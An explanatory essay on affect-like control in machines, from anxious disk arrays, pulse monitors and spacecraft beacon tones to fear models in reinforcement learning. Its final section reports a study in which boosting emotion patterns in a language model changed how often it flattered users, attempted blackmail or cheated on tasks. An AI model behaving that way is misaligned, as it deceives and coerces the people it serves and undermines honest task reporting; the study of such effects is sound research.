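An array that responded to trouble without telling anyone would have the fault that Norman had criticised in automated aircraft. In one of his cases, from 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 masked a gradual loss of power in one engine until it could no longer compensate. Norman (1990), in *The "problem" of automation*, argued that designers should make automation either less or more intelligent, because its current level was "quite inappropriate". He wanted them to assume that errors will occur and to give operators continual feedback.

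According to *Software RAID*, a set of slides about the Berkeley tests, Linux and Windows blocked access to the array after a double disk failure. Solaris kept running without warning and supplied applications with fabricated data, which corrupted the file system. Yet Solaris was the system on which nobody made a fatal error in the repair trials. Clear disk names help people repair a failure only if they know it has happened.

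Automating more of the repair work can make the remaining work harder. Brown and Patterson, in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, explained that people are left with the most obscure problems. They are most likely to make mistakes on these, especially when automation has ended their daily contact with the system. Haubert (2004), in *Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System*, raised a similar concern about storage, where automated tools prevent careless errors but may leave experienced staff less skilled and less familiar with the system. Norman later wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent. Showing operators the array's anxiety level might counter some of this, because they would know the array was in trouble before they touched it.

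Norman, Ortony and Russell also described a use for such a level among machines in a grid, where many computers share work across a network. They imagined asking one of these computers "How are you feeling?" A summary answer could steer a critical job away from a computer that is still running but has failing disks. It would be quicker to use than a long list of temperatures and error counts, though it would not explain what was wrong. The answers would also have to mean the same thing on every machine. A glitch that led Linux to stop using a disk might not register on Solaris, so the two could report very different levels of anxiety about the same fault.

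### Pulse monitors and spacecraft tones

Roy Sterritt, a computer scientist at the University of Ulster, proposed a way for machines to answer that question. Grid software already had heartbeat monitors, which check that each program keeps sending an "I am alive" signal. If the signal stops, either the program or the connection has failed. But a struggling program sends the same signal as a healthy one. In *Pulse Monitoring* (2003), Sterritt suggested adding a level of urgency to the signal, much as a person's pulse rate gives more information than a heartbeat alone. The message had to stay very short so that other machines could react to it quickly.

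Sterritt took the urgency levels from NASA's beacon monitor, first used on the Deep Space 1 mission. Spacecraft normally send engineers large amounts of routine data. With the beacon monitor, the spacecraft assessed its own condition and sent a tone to show how soon the engineers needed to make contact:

| Tone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected, and there is no need to download data |
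| Interesting | Something has happened that is not urgent, so make contact when convenient |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft's condition could get worse |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover without help |
| No tone | The beacon monitor is not operating |

NASA found that without the routine data, operators lost their feel for how the spacecraft and its parts normally behaved, and they could no longer run the data through simulations. Norman's work on automation would have predicted this drawback. NASA then had the spacecraft also send summaries of its longer-term behaviour. An anxious disk array would probably need to do the same, since an operator who sees only "calm" for two years will have little idea what to do when the level changes.

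Sterritt cited Norman, Ortony and Russell, summarised their three levels, and suggested that a pulse monitor could supply the sense of urgency that a system of affect would need. His proposal covers only part of theirs, because a pulse signals a computer's condition to other machines, whereas machine anxiety also changes how the computer itself works. Sterritt drew a diagram in which the pulse influenced affect and affect determined the machine's strategy, but he presented this as a future step.

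Sterritt and Bustard (2006), in *A health-check model for autonomic systems based on a pulse monitor*, worked out the signals in more detail. They proposed five states: healthy, active, injured, incapacitated and dead. A file server that moves files around to improve its performance is active. If it loses files through a hardware fault, it is injured, and if it runs out of disk space, it is incapacitated. The server also reports whether the trouble started in its own parts or in another machine it depends on, which helps people find the cause.

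Norman, Ortony and Russell departed from the biology on one point, preferring a steady signal that carries the system's state as a short message. A pulse that speeds up under stress would use more processing power just when the system might need it for repairs.

Neither paper reports a test of a working pulse monitor. In 2003 Sterritt wrote that a demonstration system was under development. The 2006 paper describes a study at the telecommunications company BT, where details of a fault could take up to 15 minutes to pass through the layers of management software, so customers might report it first. The study found that pulse monitors could "in principle" reduce the delay substantially.

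### Autonomic computing after 2003

IBM's programme attracted imitators. By 2006, Sterritt and Bustard could list similar initiatives at HP, Sun and Microsoft, as well as research at several universities. Most of the work concerned servers, which had become harder to maintain as companies relied on them more.

Cloud computing has since made parts of the original vision routine. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, restarts programs that stop responding and can add copies when demand rises. It also checks separately whether a program is still working and whether it is ready to receive work. The readiness check partly serves the purpose of asking a computer how it is feeling, but it normally returns only yes or no.

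Self-repair has made less difference to the work of physically replacing disks. Kishani and colleagues wrote in 2018 that in many cases people still had to step in, even in data centres with automatic fail-over. They estimated that a centre with more than a million disks should expect at least one disk failure an hour. If one replacement in ten went wrong, the operators would make two or three mistakes a day.

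Researchers have also returned to IBM's goal using language models. In a 2024 paper, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?*, Zhang and colleagues used a team of language-model agents to manage a demonstration online shop built from many small services. They defined five levels of autonomy and reported significant progress towards the third, with agents that could detect and resolve problems in the services. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones could manage. The experiment did not test whether a general state of alarm would make the agents work more carefully while a fault remained unexplained.

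## Does affect help with problems nobody foresaw?

Norman, Ortony and Russell presented affect as a way to protect disk arrays and, more generally, to cope with problems that a machine's designers had not foreseen. They relied on a distinction between strong and weak methods from the work of Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell. A strong method uses detailed knowledge of a specific kind of problem to solve it. The parity calculation in a RAID, for example, recovers a missing bit exactly but is useless for anything else. A weak method is general and needs little knowledge of the problem, but it is slower and less certain to succeed.

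Hill climbing is a standard weak method. Suppose an administrator has to choose the size of a database's memory cache but doesn't know how size affects speed. With hill climbing, the administrator changes the size a little, measures the speed, keeps the change if the database became faster, and repeats this until no small change helps. The same procedure could aim an antenna or improve a recipe, because it needs only a way to compare neighbouring options. But it can stop at a setting that is better than its neighbours and still far from the best.

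### The argument and its weak points

The argument has five steps:

1. For a known problem, an algorithm designed specifically for it is best.
2. Autonomous machines will meet problems that nobody knew about in advance.
3. Weak methods suit unknown problems better than strong ones do.
4. Affect is a weak method.
5. Affect will therefore become increasingly suitable for autonomous machines.

The claim about known problems is almost true by definition, but it leaves out how much computation a solution takes. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, addressed this in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*. He accepted that "one cannot beat the optimal solution", but the optimal algorithm may need more time or computing power than a machine has. A chess program that searches possible moves and replies would probably beat one that lets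 a state such as frustration influence its choices. Scheutz would compare the two by games won relative to the computation each used. Affect could therefore be useful even for a familiar problem, if the best algorithm takes too much computation.

Kephart and Chess gave good reason to expect unknown problems, but problems can be unknown in different ways. Designers may know which outcome would be harmful without knowing all the ways it could happen. The disk array's designers, for example, had prepared for failed disks but not for an operator who removes the wrong one. An anxiety level could help here because the harm is familiar and the software already includes precautions, such as remote checkpoints. But it could not produce a new precaution, and it would not rise if something damaged the data in a way the array could not detect.

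Ortony and colleagues agreed that strong methods are appropriate when the task and environment are predictable, as they are for most industrial robots. In other settings, they thought strong methods were inadequate unless the system could produce new ones, which would require some weak methods. On this view, a machine might use a weak method only until it had learned a better one.

The least secure claim in the argument is that affect is a weak method. Hill climbing proposes changes and tries them, whereas affect evaluates a situation and adjusts other processes. Affect could supply the measure of better and worse that hill climbing needs, or determine how large a change to try, but another process has to do the searching. Even if affect is a weak method, it may not be the right one for a given machine, because there are others, such as trial and error. The argument gives engineers a reason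 to try affect, but only a comparison with the alternatives can show whether it works better.

### Many signals, few states

Ortony and colleagues better explained what is general about affect. They wrote that it is useful in robot design because it provides data reduction. Affect maps many inputs onto a few internal states, in the simplest case just good and bad, and these states then adjust many other processes. For example, many different disappointed hopes or confirmed fears can produce the same state of distress.

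Suppose a server has 40 warning signals and 10 possible precautions. A programmer who considers every pairing has 400 decisions to make. If the signals instead feed a single anxiety level, the programmer has only 50, because 40 decisions set how much each signal raises the level and 10 set how each precaution depends on it. A new signal then requires one more decision instead of ten. Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, working at IBM, argued similarly in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002) that without a shared control state, designers have to anticipate each conflict between processes and specify a response to it, which is an "enormous design burden".

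Using a single level is simpler, but it loses information about the cause. A failing disk and an intruder on the network might both raise the level, but they call for different responses. Copying everything to a remote machine is sensible when a disk is failing, but may be disastrous if an intruder controls the remote machine. A few separate states would reduce this problem, as fear and disgust do in people, but each additional state makes the design less simple.

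### Doing the same without affect

An engineer could accept all this and still prefer other terms. Anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour, already performs the function of the Routine level's interrupt, though like surprise it has no valence. An explicit risk estimate goes further. It multiplies the probability of a loss by its cost, and the machine takes a precaution whenever it expects the precaution to save more than it costs. Unlike an anxiety level, the estimate has units, and engineers can check it against what happens.

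The difficulty is that nobody has good probabilities for problems they did not foresee. Scheutz proposed a model of mood that could fill the gap. It has two numbers between 0 and 1: P for positive affect and N for negative. Each failure moves N a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1, each success does the same for P, and both gradually return to 0. The agent then evaluates an action as

utility = (1 + P² − N²) × p × b − c

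where p is the assumed probability of success, b the benefit and c the cost.

Scheutz's example is a robot deciding whether to ask people for directions. It doesn't know that the place is too noisy for its speech recognition to work well. As an illustration, if p is 0.5, b is 10 and c is 2, the utility starts at 3. If each failure closes a fifth of the remaining distance and the decay is negligible, the utility becomes negative after seven failed attempts. It takes three attempts if the fraction is one half, and fifteen if it is one tenth. A person or a learning procedure has to choose the fraction.

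N returns to 0 slowly, so the robot also gives up sooner the next time. This is useful if the place is still noisy. But failures at unrelated tasks also raise N, so a robot that has just dropped a cup would be less willing to ask for directions. Scheutz called such mechanisms a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for accurate records of what succeeds. A machine that has those records should use them. His formula also shows that affect and risk estimates are compatible, since the mood adjusts an ordinary calculation of expected utility.

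False alarms are a problem whatever the mechanism is called. Suppose one job in 10,000 has an unforeseen fault, and a check catches nearly all of these but also flags 1% of healthy jobs. There will then be about a hundred false alarms for every real one. A machine that postponed critical work at every alarm would be useless, but it can cope by keeping an alert level that rises slightly with each alarm and then falls, provided low levels trigger only minor precautions.

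A more serious objection concerns the narrowed attention that Norman, Ortony and Russell expected anxiety to produce. Ortony and colleagues suggested that attending to local details helps an animal find the source of a threat. That makes sense if the source is nearby and recognisable, but an unfamiliar fault may have a cause that no one would think to examine. If a faulty power supply damages several disks in turn, an array that devotes all its resources to rebuilding each disk will keep losing them. People and machines facing an unforeseen problem may need the broader thinking that Norman and his co-authors associated with positive affect.

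### Experiments with affective agents

Over about a decade, Scheutz and his colleagues ran simulations comparing agents with and without affect-like control. The agents lived on an unlimited two-dimensional plane, where they had to find food to survive and reproduce. When two agents competed for the same food, each had to fight or leave. The researchers usually measured success by how many agents of each kind were alive after many generations, averaged over different starting conditions.

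One set of experiments tested whether affect-like states would evolve. An agent's movement depended on forces that drew it towards some things and pushed it away from others, and mutations could change how an internal controller altered those forces. In every run, agents evolved to move more strongly towards food or water as their supplies ran low, which Scheutz called hunger-like and thirst-like states. Fear-like states, which made agents avoid others and obstacles, also tended to evolve, but anger-like states did not. Agents with a simple ability to plan routes did no better overall than agents without one, especially once the resources used for planning were counted. This somewhat supports the idea that control that uses few resources can be better than more elaborate reasoning.

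The results on conflict are less favourable to affect. Scheutz's "adaptive rational agents" kept a tally of the conflicts they had won and lost, and used it to decide whose turn it was to get the food. More of them survived than of any other kind, including agents with a general level of anxiety or a tendency to seek conflict. In one comparison they did better than agents that feared their own kind and attacked others, at every strength of fear and aggression he tried. The tally resembles one part of the 2003 proposal, since the anxious array also keeps a record of how earlier repairs went. But the agents used their tally to make a specific decision and did not convert it into a general mood.

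Scheutz acknowledged that most of these experiments used only an overall measure of resources and did not separate those needed to build, run and change each mechanism. This gap matters because the case for affect depends on its needing few resources. The simulations also tested agents in the kind of environment they had evolved in, so they provide much more evidence about whether affect helps with recurring problems, such as hunger, than about whether it helps with unforeseen ones.

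In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) used a deep Q-network (DQN) as their baseline. This neural network learns by trial and error, from a store of recent experience, to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Once it has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of the disaster disappear from the store, so the network forgets the danger and repeats the mistake. Large penalties do not help, because the network forgets those too.

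Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model. Whenever the agent reached a catastrophe, they stored the states just before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model trained on equal numbers of both, so it kept seeing dangerous examples even after the agent had stopped visiting them. It learned to estimate F, the probability that a state would soon lead to catastrophe. The DQN then learned towards the target

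y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, max Q is the value of the best action there, and λ determines how much fear counts.

The tests used two toy problems, Adventure Seeker and balancing a pole on a moving cart, and several Atari games in which each lost life counted as a catastrophe. On the toy problems, the ordinary DQN kept returning to catastrophic states as long as it was learning, while the fearful agent learned to avoid them indefinitely. The fearful agent also scored higher in Seaquest and Asteroids, and had fewer catastrophes in Asteroids. The largest improvement was in Freeway.

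Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much fear can reduce an agent's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, a perfectly accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and danger 1% of the time, that limit is 0.005. If the best policy has to spend 40% of its time in danger, the limit rises to 0.2, which could be most of the agent's reward. Fear seemed not to help when only the last few states before a catastrophe counted as dangerous, because by then the agent could no longer escape.

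These experiments come closer to the 2003 proposal than Scheutz's do, because the fear model learns which situations lead to trouble. The researchers still had to specify in advance what counted as a catastrophe, so the result supports using affect when designers know the harm but not which situations lead to it. It supports explicit risk estimates equally well, since F is a probability and would work the same under any name. Interest in the idea has continued with *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), which draws on psychological research about phobias and about children who acquire fears from their parents.

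### Frustration, curiosity and temperamental machines

By 2004 Norman wanted machines to have other emotions besides anxiety. He told Metropolis that unsupervised machines need negative emotions for safety and positive ones for exploration and learning. He said the machines should also become frustrated or bored, so that they abandon a task that is going badly and return to it later, when the obstacle may be gone or the machine may try a different approach. This would partly correct the narrowing that anxiety causes. Network software had long done something similar without emotion, by waiting longer after each failed attempt to send a message.

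Ortony and colleagues also used affect to explain curiosity. In their account, an animal with no urgent needs has slightly positive affect, which leads it to explore. They thought a robot should work the same way, since otherwise it would do nothing until something required a response. An idle disk array, for example, might practise restoring a backup and find a fault before the backup was needed. But a timer could start the same exercise, so curiosity would add something only if it helped the machine choose what to explore.

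Norman's wider claims soon met with scepticism. In *Machines have feelings too*, published in The Independent, Arthur (2003) objected that a computer with emotions might be prone to tantrums and refuse to be interrupted. He also pointed out that pride, one of the emotions Norman suggested, requires happiness and the desire to achieve a goal, and he worried about how much processing this would take. A single anxiety level would need very little, so the objection about processing applies mainly to richer emotions. The worry about temperament is harder to dismiss. Abandoning a difficult task is only inconvenient in a vacuum cleaner, but it could do real harm in a server running a payroll, and the server's owner would want to know why it had stopped.

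### A component or a by-product

Researchers disagreed about whether to build emotion into machines at all. Sloman still held that emotions are by-products of intelligence and that intelligence doesn't need them. Alvarado and colleagues replied that a machine meant to have a human-like mind needs a mechanism specifically for producing emotional states. They thought this mechanism coordinates the layers of the system and lets the machine respond flexibly to new situations, so programmers need not list every trigger and response in advance.

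They gave two main reasons. In people, emotion influences memory, perception and attention even when nobody notices it, so thinking that seems free of emotion probably isn't. Positive affect also improves problem-solving, which is hard to explain if emotion is only an alarm or a conflict over resources. Their project, Joshua Blue, was to use valence and arousal to guide all of a machine's mental activity. At the time it was only a design, from which they expected abilities such as common sense to emerge.

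These reasons show that emotion is deeply involved in human thought, but they do not refute Sloman, who denied that a machine needs the same arrangement. The disagreement also matters less in practice than it first seems to. Sloman included alarm systems in his own designs, and Alvarado and colleagues conceded that engineers could call a coordinating mechanism something other than emotion without changing what it does. The remaining practical question is whether one shared evaluation should influence the whole machine or several specialised alarms would be better.

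### Affect in name only

The philosopher Henry Moss (2016) argued in *Genes, affect, and reason* that artificial affect is "affect in name only". Human emotions work through hormones and particular brain structures, and many of them concern courtship, children and social status, because they evolved to serve reproduction as well as survival. A robot has none of these interests. Moss imagined one that supervises a playground and calls out to a running child to stop. A mother would also consider how much the child enjoys running and how it will help her grow, but the robot pursues only the narrow goal its programmer chose.

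Moss was writing mainly about social robots, and he quoted a reply from two of their designers, Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks. They claimed only that a robot's emotions serve a practical purpose similar to that of emotions in animals, not that they are the same as a person's. Norman, Ortony and Russell could give the same reply, since a disk array needs no empathy. But the playground example raises a difficulty for machines with broader tasks. Evolution gave animals a wide range of things to care about, which helps them judge events they have never met. A machine can judge a new event only by the values its designers gave it or that it has learned. The rule "do not lose data" covers most of what matters for a disk array, but no such rule would be enough for a robot looking after children.

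### Whether machines feel

Ortony and colleagues chose to "finesse" the question of whether robots can have feelings, and discussed only what affect does. They defined a feeling as awareness of a bodily state or change, and wrote that nobody knew how to build that experience into a machine. Setting the question aside is reasonable for a disk array, whose anxiety level could be a single number, but it becomes harder to justify the more a machine resembles a person.

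Scheutz, in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, described risks in building robots with or without affect. If a robot helping an elderly patient out of bed shows no sympathy for her pain, she may believe it doesn't care. If it only pretends to care, she may become attached to something that can exploit her affection. If its affect is genuine, the robot could suffer. Scheutz nevertheless favoured developing affective machines, as the lesser evil.

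Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, sought emotion-like control that would lower that risk. In his design, the machine's unmet needs and its memories of similar situations together produce an affective state, which influences a choice between broad policies such as approaching and fleeing. Merely naming a variable "fear" would not make it an affective state in this sense. He ruled out several features that major theories link with consciousness, including any representation of the machine's own internal states as such. He offered the design as evidence that emotion-like control can be separated from those features, but not as proof that the machine would lack experience. Something like the Reaction and Routine levels might fit within his limits, but Reflection would not, because its purpose is to examine the system's own operations.

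### Emotion representations in language models

Recent work has found that language models have emotion-related states that nobody deliberately designed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and found a characteristic pattern of internal activation for each emotion. They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Formatting data scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by an average of 303. Such patterns also influenced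 how often the model flattered users, attempted blackmail or cheated on tasks.

The model learned these patterns largely from human writing, where predicting what people will do often depends on knowing how they feel. The patterns represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including the fear of a user who reports a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that amounted to an emotional state of the assistant, though the model can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation. They drew no conclusion about whether it feels anything. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepted that the patterns affect behaviour but considered it unproven that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act as affect does. The regulator proposed in 2003 would be almost the reverse of this model, because an anxious disk array would have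 a lasting state that depended on its own condition but no concept of anxiety.
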